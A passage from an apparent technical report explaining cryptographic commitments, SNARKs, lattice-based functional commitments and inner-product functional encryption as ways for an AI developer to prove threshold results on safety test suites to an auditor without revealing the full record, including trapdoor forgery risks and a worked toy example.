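This version isn't hiding enough for test results. The same record always gives the same $C$, so an auditor could find the record by guessing, as with the bare hash. The guarantee that Kate and colleagues give for it concerns polynomials with random coefficients, and a list consisting almost entirely of ones is far from random. Their second version adds another public element $h$, with its own published powers, and a random polynomial $\hat\varphi$:

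$$C = g^{\varphi(\alpha)}\, h^{\hat\varphi(\alpha)}.$$

To open the count, the developer reveals $y$, $\hat\varphi(1)$ and one group element $w$ built from both quotients, and the auditor adjusts the check to match. $C$ now has the same distribution for every record. The proof reveals nothing more, because $C$ and the two revealed values already determine the only $w$ that the auditor would accept. A group element takes 48 bytes on a widely used curve, so the whole opening takes less than 100 bytes, compared with about 8.3 kilobytes for the Merkle tree.

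Libert and colleagues handle arbitrary weights with a related technique. Their commitment hides the sum of $x_j \alpha^j$ in the exponent. The auditor pairs it with the weights in reverse order, as the sum of $a_i \alpha^{n+1-i}$, where $n$ is the length of the record. The pairing multiplies the two sums, and the terms with $i = j$ all contain $\alpha^{n+1}$, with coefficients that add up to $\langle a, x\rangle$. The public parameters contain the powers that the developer needs to account for the other terms, but not $\alpha^{n+1}$. A developer who claimed a wrong total would need that missing power, which is the scheme's trapdoor, to make the equation balance.

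Neither scheme checks that the committed numbers are bits. A developer could commit to a list that starts with 250 and continues with zeros, and then correctly prove that it adds up to 250. Spot checks of single results would probably miss the 250. To rule this out, the developer has to prove the quadratic condition $x_i(x_i - 1) = 0$ for every item.

### Why a threshold is harder

In the running example, the auditor should learn only whether the count reaches 244. The schemes above calculate modulo a large prime $p$, where numbers wrap around and have no natural order. For example, $-1$ and $p - 1$ are the same number, so the condition that the count minus 244 is not negative cannot be expressed directly as a weighted sum.

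A linear scheme can sometimes handle a nonlinear function if someone transforms the input first. For example, to evaluate a secret polynomial at a public point, the auditor can compute the powers of the point, which leaves a weighted sum of the secret coefficients. But when the input to be transformed is secret, only the developer can transform it, and the auditor needs evidence that the developer did so correctly. The developer could simply append $f(x)$ to the committed list and open that entry, but as with the extra Merkle leaf that reads "250 passes", this would prove only that the developer committed to the value, not that the value is correct.

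De Castro and Peikert report that, until about 2021, every functional commitment with a certain kind of security proof (explained below) covered only functions that reduce to weighted sums in this way. The first such scheme to cover other functions needed an authority to stay online and issue a key for each opening.

### A short commitment plus a succinct proof

For any function $f$, the developer can publish a short hiding commitment to a record $x$, such as the salted hash, and later give a zero-knowledge proof that the committed record satisfies $f(x) = y$. If the proof is also short and needs no back-and-forth between the parties, cryptographers call it a zk-SNARK, where SNARK stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

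To use a proof system of this kind, the developer has to express the property as equations. For the threshold, the developer adds four secret bits $t_0, \dots, t_3$ and proves that

$$x_i(x_i - 1) = 0 \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 256, \qquad t_k(t_k - 1) = 0 \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, 3,$$

$$x_1 + \dots + x_{256} - 244 = t_0 + 2t_1 + 4t_2 + 8t_3.$$

The right-hand side can take only the values 0 to 15. A record with 243 passes would require it to equal $-1$, which is impossible, and an honest record needs a value of at most 12. So the threshold takes only 261 equations. Proving the hash takes much more computation. Usual encodings of SHA-256 need very roughly 25,000 multiplications per 64-byte block, and the salted record fills three blocks. This is why designers of proof systems prefer algebraic commitments, like that of Kate and colleagues, or hash functions designed for such proofs.

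The theoretical objection to this route concerns the assumptions behind its security proofs. Cryptographers call an assumption falsifiable if a challenger can set a puzzle and efficiently check whether somebody has solved it. The polynomial scheme relies on the falsifiable assumption that, given the powers of $\alpha$, nobody can feasibly find a number $s$ together with $g^{1/(\alpha + s)}$. Whoever picked $\alpha$ can check an answer, so a successful attack would verifiably disprove the assumption. Many SNARKs rest on a knowledge assumption, which holds that anyone who produces a valid proof must have the secret data in some recoverable form. No puzzle can test that, because disproving it would require showing that no method of recovering the data exists. Other SNARKs rely on treating a hash function's outputs as perfectly random, which is not true of any real hash function. De Castro and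 Peikert cite a 2011 theorem that no security proof of the usual style can base a fully general SNARK on a falsifiable assumption.

Knowledge assumptions sometimes fail. Wee and Wu found evidence against one that another group proposed in 2022 for lattice-based proofs, and they found a direct attack on a variant of that group's linear commitment. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and problems about them are thought to resist quantum computers, unlike those behind pairings. *Orbweaver* (Fisch, Liu and Vesely, 2024) gives a lattice scheme for linear functions over the integers, with proofs that grow only as the logarithm of the list's length. It also relies partly on a knowledge assumption from this family, so a user would want to know whether the attack works against its version.

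Even so, a developer who wanted to prove the threshold today would probably take the generic route, because it handles any function, hides the record by design, and runs on software that engineers keep improving. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* describes a new version of Jolt, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The new version replaces elliptic curves with lattices. Its developers say it resists quantum attacks and is also faster, and they attribute the speed mainly to using 128-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones.

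### Schemes for all functions

Since 2023, several groups have built functional commitments for general functions that rely on falsifiable assumptions and don't need an online authority. These schemes represent the function as a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's size is the number of values it handles, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

*Succinct Vector, Polynomial, and Functional Commitments from Lattices* (Wee and Wu, 2023) presents a commitment scheme that keeps the data secret and lets the developer reveal the output of any circuit of limited depth. The developer combines proofs for two committed bits into a proof for their product, and continues gate by gate until it has a proof for the circuit's output. The commitment and proof grow with the depth of the circuit but barely with the length of the record. Security depends on a new assumption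 related to the well-studied short integer solution problem (SIS), which is to find a short nonzero solution to a system of linear equations modulo a number. The assumption is falsifiable, but cryptanalysts have had little time to attack it. Two other drawbacks are that setup has a trapdoor and that the auditor's checking time grows with the size of the function.

De Castro and Peikert need only standard SIS, and their public parameters are simply random numbers, so no trapdoor ever exists. They hide the function. Setup publishes a random matrix $\mathbf{C}$, and to commit to $f$ the developer carries out the gates of $f$ on $\mathbf{C}$, by rules borrowed from encryption that allows computing on hidden data. The resulting matrix $\mathbf{C}_f$ is the commitment. To open it at an input $z$, the developer produces a matrix $\mathbf{S}$ of small numbers such that

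$$(\mathbf{C} - z \otimes \mathbf{G})\,\mathbf{S} = \mathbf{C}_f - f(z)\,\mathbf{G},$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is a fixed public matrix and $z \otimes \mathbf{G}$ encodes the input. The auditor checks the equation and that the entries of $\mathbf{S}$ are small. Two proofs of different values at the same $z$ would yield a solution to SIS.

In this scheme $\mathbf{S}$ grows with the length of the input, which is a drawback for long prompts but would hardly matter in the running example. The developer can hide the record inside the function by letting $F_x(s, t)$ equal 1 if suite $s$ has at least $t$ passes, and then open the commitment at $s = 1$ and $t = 244$. The input is only 11 bits long, with two bits for the suite and nine for the threshold.

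Both schemes have a variant that hides the secret, but it satisfies only target binding, which holds if the committer made the commitment honestly. In an audit, the committer is the developer, whose honesty is in question. The developer would have to add a proof that it made the commitment correctly, or keep the fully binding version and prove in zero knowledge that a valid opening exists. De Castro and Peikert note that their check is a simple linear equation, which suits existing zero-knowledge proof systems. Either remedy brings back some of the machinery that the schemes were meant to avoid.

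The difficulty with pairing-based schemes is the size of the public parameters. Wee and Wu, in *Succinct Functional Commitments for Circuits from k-Lin*, give a proof with a constant size of 54 group elements under a standard assumption. The developer commits twice to all the values inside the circuit and shows that each value in one list follows from earlier values in the other. But the public parameters grow with the fifth power of the circuit's size. Balbás, Fiore and Lai (2026), in *Pairing-based Functional Commitments for Circuits with Shorter Parameters*, call such sizes prohibitive and reduce the growth to the cube of the circuit's size, but their proofs grow with the circuit's depth.

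| Scheme | Secret | Setup | Public parameters grow with | Proof grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wee and Wu, lattices | Data | Trapdoor | Square of the record's length | Depth |
| De Castro and Peikert | Function | Public random numbers | Length of the input | Length of the input, and depth |
| Wee and Wu, pairings | Data | Trapdoor | Fifth power of circuit size | Nothing |
| Balbás and colleagues | Data | Trapdoor | Cube of circuit size | Depth |

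A circuit that reads the whole record handles at least 1,024 values. At 48 bytes per group element, and ignoring constant factors, the fifth power comes to about 54 petabytes and the cube to about 52 gigabytes. Even 52 gigabytes is far too much for a question about 128 bytes of data. Lattice-based schemes look more promising. Wee's *Functional Commitments and SNARGs for P/poly from SIS* presents a 2025 scheme for circuits that Balbás and colleagues describe as almost optimal in its sizes. That description refers to growth rates, which can hide large constants, so an auditor would want to see running times before choosing such a scheme.

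### Committing to a secret function in practice

Boneh and colleagues take a different approach to hiding the function, and it has led to working code. They start from a kind of zk-SNARK that condenses a circuit into a short key, which the checker can use without reading the circuit again. Daza, Montes and Ràfols, in the slides *Improving the Efficiency of Function-Hiding Functional Commitments*, give two reasons why this key is not yet a commitment to the function. First, the proof system relies on an honest party to condense the circuit, but here the developer does it. Second, an ordinary zero-knowledge proof protects a circuit's secret inputs but may leak information about the circuit itself.

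The remaining problem is that a circuit can describe a relation that allows several outputs for one input. Mohnblatt gives the example $x^2 + y^2 = 100$. At $x = 0$, the committer can choose to prove either $y = 10$ or $y = -10$, and nobody else can spot the ambiguity because the circuit is secret. A developer could use this to prepare a "model" with both a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

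Boneh and colleagues close the gap with a proof of function relation. Without revealing the circuit, the developer shows that the circuit's values are listed in an order where each new value depends only on earlier ones, so every input has exactly one output. Boneh and colleagues also modify two existing proof systems, Marlin and PLONK, to hide the circuit. Both use polynomial commitments, so the scheme of Kate and colleagues is a component here too.

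Hiding the circuit made the proofs large, at about 21 kilobytes, partly because it roughly doubled the number of polynomials. *Improving Function-Hiding Functional Commitments* (Daza, Montes and Ràfols) cut the proofs to under 1.6 kilobytes and made them faster to generate and check. Its method mixes random numbers into the encoding of the function itself, so the proof can reveal a few values of the encoded polynomials without revealing the function. The simpler, non-hiding version of the polynomial commitment is therefore enough.

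Mohnblatt and Andrija Novakovic wrote a proof-of-concept implementation of Boneh and colleagues' Marlin-based scheme, including a compiler that turns circuits into the required ordered form. The implementation shows that the construction runs, but does not show that it can handle a language model. Both schemes need an upper limit on the size of the circuit. A model that uses a billion parameters per token performs at least about a billion multiplications per token, and the developer has to account for all of them, even if the final proof is short.

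## Opening keys issued by an online authority

*Vector and Functional Commitments from Lattices* (Peikert, Pepin and Sharp, 2021) describes the first functional commitment to support more than weighted sums under a falsifiable assumption. The scheme requires an authority that stays online after setup and issues a public opening key for each function whose value somebody wants to prove. A developer cannot prove a property until the authority has issued the key for it. This is inconvenient for most uses of commitments, but it could be useful in an audit because somebody outside the company decides which properties the developer can prove.

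### Short integer solutions and lattice trapdoors

The scheme's security rests on SIS, the short integer solution problem from the previous section. Given a random matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of whole numbers modulo $q$, the problem is to find a column $\mathbf{z}$ of integers, not all zero, such that $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{0}$ modulo $q$ and the length of $\mathbf{z}$ is at most some bound $\beta$. Without the bound, this is ordinary linear algebra. Even with the bound, a single row is easy. For example, if $q = 13$ and the row is $(5, 8, 11)$, the column $(1, 1, 0)$ works because $5 + 8 = 13$. With hundreds of rows and a suitable bound, nobody knows an efficient method. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts the main reason for confidence that SIS is hard, which is Ajtai's 1996 proof that solving random instances is at least as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in their worst cases.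 Dilithium, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST has adopted, relies on a structured version of SIS, as *Quantum algorithm for Discrete Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes.

A lattice trapdoor is a secret $\mathbf{T}$ that makes such problems easy for one particular matrix $\mathbf{A}$. The authority must create $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{T}$ together, since nobody can feasibly find a trapdoor for a random matrix afterwards. Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan showed how to do this and how the holder of $\mathbf{T}$ can find a short $\mathbf{r}$ with $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{u}$ for any target $\mathbf{u}$, without $\mathbf{r}$ revealing $\mathbf{T}$. According to *Beyond LWE*, Micciancio and Peikert later simplified the method with a fixed public "gadget" matrix $\mathbf{G}$. $\mathbf{G}$ is usually built from powers of two, so anyone can find a solution for a target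 by writing the target's numbers in binary. The trapdoor is a short matrix linking $\mathbf{A}$ to $\mathbf{G}$, which lets its holder turn an easy solution for $\mathbf{G}$ into a short one for $\mathbf{A}$.

### The scheme step by step

Let $m$ be the committed data (the record $x$ in the running example). The construction swaps the usual roles of data and function by treating $m$ as a program $U_m$ that takes a function $f$, described by bits $f_1, f_2, \dots$, and returns $f(m)$.

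1. The authority makes $\mathbf{A}$ with its trapdoor $\mathbf{T}$ and picks a random matrix $\mathbf{C}$, which has one block $\mathbf{C}_i$ for each bit of a function's description. It publishes $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{C}$ and keeps $\mathbf{T}$. Anyone can then compute, for each function, a variant $\mathbf{A}_f = \mathbf{A} - [\,\mathbf{0} \mid \mathbf{H}_f \mathbf{G}\,]$, where $\mathbf{H}_f$ is a square matrix that encodes $f$. The trapdoor works for all these variants.
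2. The developer runs $U_m$ on the blocks of $\mathbf{C}$, gate by gate, and publishes the result $\mathbf{C}_m$ as the commitment. This takes only $\mathbf{C}$ and $m$.
3. For an agreed function $f$, the authority uses $\mathbf{T}$ to find a short matrix $\mathbf{R}_f$ such that $\mathbf{C} = \mathbf{A}_f \mathbf{R}_f + [\,f_1\mathbf{G} \mid f_2\mathbf{G} \mid \dots\,]$. This is the opening key, and the authority publishes it.
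4. The developer repeats the computation from step 2 while tracking what happens to $\mathbf{R}_f$ along the way. The outcome is a fairly short matrix $\mathbf{R}$, which is the proof that $f(m) = y$.
5. The auditor checks that $\mathbf{C}_m = \mathbf{A}_f \mathbf{R} + y\,\mathbf{G}$ and that no column of $\mathbf{R}$ is longer than a fixed bound $\gamma$.

The gate rules come from homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. Suppose that two blocks satisfy $\mathbf{C}_1 = \mathbf{A}_f\mathbf{R}_1 + f_1\mathbf{G}$ and $\mathbf{C}_2 = \mathbf{A}_f\mathbf{R}_2 + f_2\mathbf{G}$. To add the two hidden bits, the developer adds the blocks:

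$$\mathbf{C}_1 + \mathbf{C}_2 = \mathbf{A}_f(\mathbf{R}_1 + \mathbf{R}_2) + (f_1 + f_2)\,\mathbf{G}.$$

To multiply them, the developer writes $\mathbf{C}_2$ in binary as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ of zeros and ones, with $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{C}_2$, and computes

$$\mathbf{C}_1 \mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A}_f(\mathbf{R}_1 \mathbf{B} + f_1 \mathbf{R}_2) + f_1 f_2\,\mathbf{G}.$$

The left-hand sides contain neither $f$ nor any key, so the developer can commit first, agree on a property with the auditor later, and then use a key that the authority issues after that. In their 2021 talk, Peikert and colleagues call $\mathbf{C}$ a "superposition of commitments" to all the functions at once. In *Unexpected Applications of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Peikert (2023) includes functional commitments among the surprising uses of these techniques because nobody decrypts anything.

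The matrices in the brackets grow with every gate. In the worst case, each layer of a circuit multiplies their length by about $w + 1$, where $w$ is the number of columns of $\mathbf{G}$. The bound $\gamma$ must allow for this growth, and $q$ must be larger than $\gamma$, so deep circuits need larger values of both.

### Proving the pass count and the threshold

For a pass count, the scheme needs no multiplication of hidden values. The function's description is a list of 1,024 weights, so $\mathbf{C}$ has 1,024 blocks, and the developer commits by adding up the blocks for the items that the model passed:

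$$\mathbf{C}_m = x_1\mathbf{C}_1 + x_2\mathbf{C}_2 + \dots + x_{1024}\mathbf{C}_{1024}.$$

The authority publishes the opening key for the weights that count the hazardous-request suite, and this key also has 1,024 blocks. The developer adds up the key's blocks for the same passed items, and the total is a proof that the suite has, say, 250 passes. Proofs for the same function can also be added, so a developer with two test runs under two commitments could prove their combined number of passes by adding the commitments and adding the proofs, under a slightly looser length bound.

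Checking the threshold requires multiplication. The small family of circuits from the previous section, "suite $s$ has at least $t$ passes", is enough, though the parties could allow every circuit up to some size. The 11-bit description of the agreed property, "suite 1 has at least 244 passes", is 00 for suite 1 followed by 011110100, which is 244 in binary. The developer builds a comparison circuit from the model's four pass counts and runs it on the 11 blocks of $\mathbf{C}$. The key for this property then yields a proof that the answer is 1.

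The scheme saves no space on a record this small. With illustrative values of 1,000 rows and a 64-bit modulus, the commitment for a yes-or-no function can be compressed to a single column of 8 kilobytes, but the record is only 128 bytes. Each block of an opening key has about 12 billion entries, so a key with 11 blocks would take up more than 100 gigabytes. Peikert and colleagues call the version for sums "potentially practical", especially with rings, which are structured matrices in which a few entries determine the rest. Rings would shrink the keys roughly a thousandfold at these values.

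The smaller keys depend on a less certain assumption, that structured lattice problems are hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its Claude models, for structured lattice problems. These include the ring version of a close relative of SIS, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. The attack is not a practical threat, since researchers told NPR that the necessary quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Still, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The basic scheme, which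 has enormous keys, uses unstructured lattices.

### Public keys and control over what can be proved

The authority never receives the test results. A request for a key contains only the description of $f$, and the developer alone computes the commitment and the proof. The trapdoor does not help the authority read $\mathbf{C}_m$ either, because the developer made $\mathbf{C}_m$ from the record and the random matrix $\mathbf{C}$. The authority does learn which properties people are interested in.

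Opening keys do not need to be secret. The authority can post $\mathbf{R}_f$ on a public bulletin board, and every developer who uses the same parameters can apply it to any number of commitments. In many encryption schemes with a similar authority, by contrast, each key has to reach one person over a private channel. Anyone can check a posted key against the equation in step 3 and measure its length, so the authority cannot pass off a key for one function as a key for another.

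The authority decides which keys to issue, and so controls which properties developers can prove. Suppose it has issued only the key for "suite 1, at least 244". An auditor then cannot find the exact count by pressing the developer to prove 245, then 246, and so on, and a developer with 240 passes cannot lower the threshold to 240 after seeing the results. The authority could enforce these limits by accepting only key requests that both the developer and the auditor have signed.

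This control has limits. The authority cannot recall a published key, and the key works for every past or future commitment made under the same parameters, including those of companies that had no part in the request. A developer can still disclose more by handing over the record itself. If the authority refuses a request or goes out of business, nobody can prove the new property.

### Forging a proof with the trapdoor

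The auditor accepts any short $\mathbf{R}$ that satisfies $\mathbf{C}_m = \mathbf{A}_f\mathbf{R} + y\,\mathbf{G}$. Whoever holds $\mathbf{T}$ can pick a false value $y'$, calculate the target $\mathbf{C}_m - y'\mathbf{G}$, and use the trapdoor to find a short $\mathbf{R}'$ with

$$\mathbf{A}_f \mathbf{R}' = \mathbf{C}_m - y'\,\mathbf{G}.$$

This $\mathbf{R}'$ passes both of the auditor's checks. The forger needs neither the record nor the developer's cooperation, and can repeat the forgery for every value and every function.

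An authority colluding with a developer could therefore certify a model that failed 16 of the 256 hazardous requests. A hostile authority could also produce a false proof that a good model missed the threshold. The developer could then publish the honest proof, and the contradiction would show everyone that somebody had used the trapdoor or broken SIS. When the authority and developer collude, neither has any reason to publish the honest proof, so there is no such evidence.

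The authority can also give this power away by accident. Suppose that it answers two requests for the same function with two different keys, $\mathbf{R}_f$ and $\mathbf{R}'_f$. Both satisfy the equation in step 3, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbf{A}_f(\mathbf{R}_f - \mathbf{R}'_f) = \mathbf{0}.$$

Each nonzero column of the difference is a short solution to SIS for $\mathbf{A}_f$. A pair of keys gives enough of these solutions that a reader of the bulletin board could generally assemble a trapdoor for $\mathbf{A}_f$ and forge any answer to that question. Peikert and colleagues therefore require that repeated requests for a function always return the same key. The authority can look up the keys it has already issued, or derive the randomness for each key from a fixed secret and the function's description. Looking up keys is riskier if the authority runs several servers or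 has to restore one from an old backup.

Keys for different functions would cause the same problem if they all used the same $\mathbf{A}$. Each key opens $\mathbf{C}$ as a commitment to a different description, and de Castro and Peikert point out that opening $\mathbf{C}$ to two different descriptions under one matrix is insecure. Each function $f$ therefore has its own variant $\mathbf{A}_f$.

### What the security theorem guarantees

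Peikert and colleagues adapt the function-binding game from the previous section. The attacker must now name its target $f^*$ before receiving $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{C}$, and may then request opening keys for any functions, including $f^*$. The theorem shows that any efficient attacker can be converted into a SIS solver that takes about as long and succeeds almost as often. The proof closely resembles the one in the same paper for a simpler commitment to lists.

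The solver receives a random matrix $\bar{\mathbf{A}}$ and plays the part of the authority. Because it knows $f^*$ in advance, it can build $\mathbf{A}$ so that $\mathbf{A}_{f^*} = \bar{\mathbf{A}}\mathbf{T}$ for a short $\mathbf{T}$. This $\mathbf{T}$ works as a trapdoor for every function except $f^*$, which lets the solver issue all the other keys honestly. For $f^*$ the solver works backwards: it picks a short random key first and then calculates the $\mathbf{C}$ that fits, which still looks random to the attacker. If the attacker now returns a proof $\mathbf{R}$ of $y$ and a proof $\mathbf{R}'$ of $y'$, subtracting the two verification equations gives

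$$\bar{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{T}(\mathbf{R} - \mathbf{R}') = (y' - y)\,\mathbf{G}.$$

For a yes-or-no function, $y' - y$ is 1 or $-1$, and one column of $\mathbf{G}$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The corresponding column of $\mathbf{T}(\mathbf{R} - \mathbf{R}')$ is short, and multiplying it by $\bar{\mathbf{A}}$ gives a short nonzero column, which solves the standard variant of SIS in which the product may be short instead of zero. The solver can make only one key for $f^*$ in this way, so the proof would fail if the authority issued two.

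The guarantee is weaker than an auditor would like because it covers only attackers who choose $f^*$ before seeing the public parameters, and a real attacker would study them first. The usual fix is to have the solver guess $f^*$, which divides its chance of success by the number of functions. The threshold family has 1,024 meaningful functions, so an attacker who succeeds once in a million attempts yields a solver that succeeds about once in a billion. Slightly larger parameters compensate for this loss. For the family of all functions with 1,000-bit descriptions, the loss is a factor of $2^{1000}$. Peikert and colleagues think known techniques could avoid the loss but do not work this out.

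The theorem also does not guarantee that a record exists. A dishonest developer could publish $\mathbf{G}$ as the commitment. The all-zeros matrix would then be accepted as proof that any yes-or-no function has the answer 1, because $\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{A}_f\mathbf{0} + 1\cdot\mathbf{G}$. An auditor would spot this commitment, but the developer can disguise the trick by taking any circuit that maps descriptions of functions to the desired answers and running it on $\mathbf{C}$. If the audit covers only one property, this is no worse than committing to 1,024 invented passes. If it covers several, the developer could prove both "at least 244 passes" and "at most 100 passes" about the same suite. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove separately that the commitment came from an actual record.

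### The construction does not hide the record

As published, the scheme is binding but not hiding. The developer uses no random numbers in step 2, so an auditor can test guesses, as with a bare hash. For the pass count, the auditor can recover the entire record without guessing, including the list of failed items, by using linear algebra. The blocks $\mathbf{C}_i$ are public, and $\mathbf{C}_m$ is their sum over the passed items, which gives millions of equations for 1,024 unknown bits. The proof $\mathbf{R}$ leaks the record in the same way, because it is a sum of public blocks of the key.

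The threshold version leaks less, because the commitment depends only on the four pass counts. But if no suite has more than 20 failures, there are only $21^4 = 194{,}481$ combinations to try.

Two additions that de Castro and Peikert suggest for their later scheme would also suit this one. First, the developer would run the circuit in step 2 with a randomised method, so that the commitment reveals nothing about $m$. Second, the developer would replace $\mathbf{R}$ with a zero-knowledge proof that a valid $\mathbf{R}$ exists. Selective disclosure needs both additions, but the second requires a general proof system, which could have handled the threshold without any opening keys.

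### When the authority can leave

The authority has to stay online only if there are too many functions to issue every key in advance. Peikert and colleagues note that for a short list of functions, it can publish all the keys at once and then go offline permanently. The threshold family needs 1,024 keys, and the running example needs one. But there are $2^{1024}$ ways to select items from a 1,024-item record, so an authority that wants to support counts over any selection has to keep answering requests. An authority that publishes all its keys in advance should then destroy $\mathbf{T}$. If it does, nobody can use the trapdoor to forge proofs or issue further keys, and the list of provable properties is fixed. Developers and auditors who later want a different property have to start again with new parameters and new commitments.

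De Castro and Peikert call the online model "strong and non-standard", and their own scheme, described in the previous section, needs no authority. Many other commitment schemes also start from a trapdoor, but the party that made it can destroy it right after setup. An online authority has to keep its trapdoor $\mathbf{T}$ usable for years, where thieves, dishonest staff or governments could get at it, and anyone who obtained it could forge proofs about every commitment made under those parameters. In return, users get proofs whose size hardly depends on the length of the function's description, whereas proofs in De Castro and Peikert's scheme grow with it. For an audit with 11-bit descriptions, that is a small gain for so much trust, and an authority that publishes a few keys and then shuts down would be safer.

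## Keys that decrypt only the agreed property

A developer with an opening key can prove a property but must make the proof itself. Functional encryption leaves that work to the auditor. The developer encrypts the whole record once, and the authority gives the auditor a function key that decrypts only the value of the agreed property. However, the authority needs a master secret key, and whoever holds it can decrypt everything.

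### Four algorithms and a security game

The general definition comes from *Functional Encryption* by Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2011).

1. The authority runs Setup, which outputs a public key and a master secret key.
2. The authority runs KeyGen on the master secret key and a function $f$, and sends the resulting function key $sk_f$ to the auditor.
3. The developer runs Encrypt on the public key and the record $x$, which gives a ciphertext.
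4. The auditor runs Decrypt on $sk_f$ and the ciphertext, and gets $f(x)$.

The auditor should learn nothing about $x$ beyond $f(x)$ and the record's length. Boneh, Sahai and Waters first express this requirement as a game. An attacker collects function keys and chooses two records that have the same value under every one of them. With the key for the hazardous-request count, for example, the attacker could choose two records that each have 250 passes but different failures. The attacker then receives an encryption of one of the two records and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. Since the attacker may hold many keys, the definition also covers auditors who pool theirs.

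For some functions, an insecure scheme can pass this game. Suppose the only function key reveals the record's output under a one-to-one function that nobody can reverse. Different records have different outputs, so the attacker cannot name an allowed pair, and even a scheme that published the record in the clear would count as secure. A stronger definition requires that someone who knows only $f(x)$ could simulate everything the auditor sees. Boneh, Sahai and Waters prove that no scheme can meet their version of this definition unless its security proof treats a hash function as perfectly random. The gap between the two definitions matters less for pass counts, because anyone who knows a total can easily write down many records that have it.

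If everyone knows the possible functions in advance, ordinary encryption is enough. The authority makes one key pair per function, the developer encrypts each answer under the matching public key, and the auditor gets one of the secret keys. For the 1,024 properties of the form "suite $s$ has at least $t$ passes", that takes 1,024 encrypted bits, or about 64 kilobytes. But the developer computes all the answers, and nothing ensures that these answers are consistent with one another or with a record. Proper functional encryption derives every answer from one encrypted record, and the authority can choose the function later.

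### Keys that open a whole record or nothing

Attribute-based encryption is a special case. Each ciphertext carries a message and a list of attributes, and each key carries a rule, such as "attribute A and attribute B". The key decrypts the whole message if the attributes satisfy the rule, and none of it otherwise. In a second version, the ciphertext carries the rule and the key carries the attributes.

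A developer could encrypt the transcript of every test item in this way, with the attributes "hazardous-request suite" and "failed" where they apply. An incident investigator could then get a key for transcripts with both attributes and read them in full. But nobody can use a key of this kind to get a pass count without decrypting the items counted. Anyone can also read the attributes in the usual schemes, so the label "failed" would reveal which items failed.

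Predicate encryption hides the attributes too. In a scheme by Katz, Sahai and Waters, both the ciphertext and the key carry a list of numbers, and the key opens the message exactly when the inner product of the two lists is zero. This can handle the threshold in the running example. The developer encrypts the powers $1, k, k^2, \dots, k^{13}$ of the pass count $k$, and the authority puts into the key the coefficients of

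$$P(t) = (t - 244)(t - 245)\cdots(t - 256).$$

The inner product is $P(k)$, which is zero exactly when $k$ lies between 244 and 256. If the developer encrypted the powers of the true count, the auditor learns whether the model reached the threshold but not the count itself.

### An inner-product scheme, worked through

In *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products*, Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues (2015) gave up general functions to make functional encryption usable. Their scheme reveals a weighted sum $\langle x, y \rangle$ of the record $x$ with weights $y$, such as a pass count. One of their examples is a course grade in which tests, quizzes and a project have different weights.

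The scheme uses a group of prime order $p$ with a public element $g$. Elliptic curve groups are suitable, and the scheme needs no pairing. The toy example below has four results $x = (1, 0, 1, 1)$ and weights $y = (1, 1, 1, 1)$. Its group is the powers of 2 modulo 23, so $g = 2$ and $p = 11$, whereas a real group has about $2^{256}$ elements.

1. **Setup.** The authority picks secret numbers $s_1, \dots, s_4$ and publishes $h_i = g^{s_i}$. With $s = (3, 5, 2, 9)$, the public key is $(8, 9, 4, 6)$. The list $s$ is the master secret key.
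2. **Encryption.** The developer picks a random $r$ and computes $c_0 = g^r$ and $c_i = h_i^r\, g^{x_i}$. With $r = 4$, the ciphertext is $c_0 = 16$ and $(c_1, \dots, c_4) = (4, 6, 6, 16)$.
3. **Function key.** The authority computes $sk_y = y_1 s_1 + \dots + y_4 s_4$. Here that is $3 + 5 + 2 + 9 = 19$, or 8 modulo 11.
4. **Decryption.** The auditor computes

$$\frac{c_1^{y_1} c_2^{y_2} c_3^{y_3} c_4^{y_4}}{c_0^{\,sk_y}} = \frac{g^{\,r\langle s, y\rangle + \langle x, y\rangle}}{g^{\,r\langle s, y\rangle}} = g^{\langle x, y\rangle}.$$

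In the example, the top is $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 6 \cdot 16$, or 4 modulo 23, and the bottom is $16^8$, or 12. Dividing gives 8, which is $2^3$, so the model passed three items.

The second and third items both encrypt to 6, although one is a failure and the other a pass. The factor $h_i^r$ masks each result, and the function key removes only the combined mask of the whole sum. Security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that nobody who sees $g^a$ and $g^b$ can tell $g^{ab}$ from a random group element.

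The last step requires finding an exponent, which is infeasible if the exponent is large, so the scheme works only for small answers. The auditor can find a pass count between 0 and 256 by trying every value. With 32-byte group elements, the ciphertext for the full record of 1,024 results takes about 33 kilobytes, and the function key takes 32 bytes. Abdalla and colleagues also give a lattice version that avoids the search.

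Their proof covers only attackers who name their two records before seeing the public key, much like the proof for opening keys. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé later removed this restriction in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*.

### Function keys add up

A function key is a weighted sum of the master secrets, so for any two lists of weights,

$$sk_y + sk_{y'} = \langle y, s\rangle + \langle y', s\rangle = sk_{y + y'}.$$

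Auditors can also combine keys by subtracting them. Suppose one auditor has the key for $(1,1,1,1)$, which is 8, and another has the key for $(1,1,1,0)$, which is $3 + 5 + 2 = 10$. The difference is $-2$, or 9 modulo 11. This is $s_4$, the key that reveals the fourth result alone. Neither auditor asked for a key to a single result, and the authority has no record that anyone can now read the fourth.

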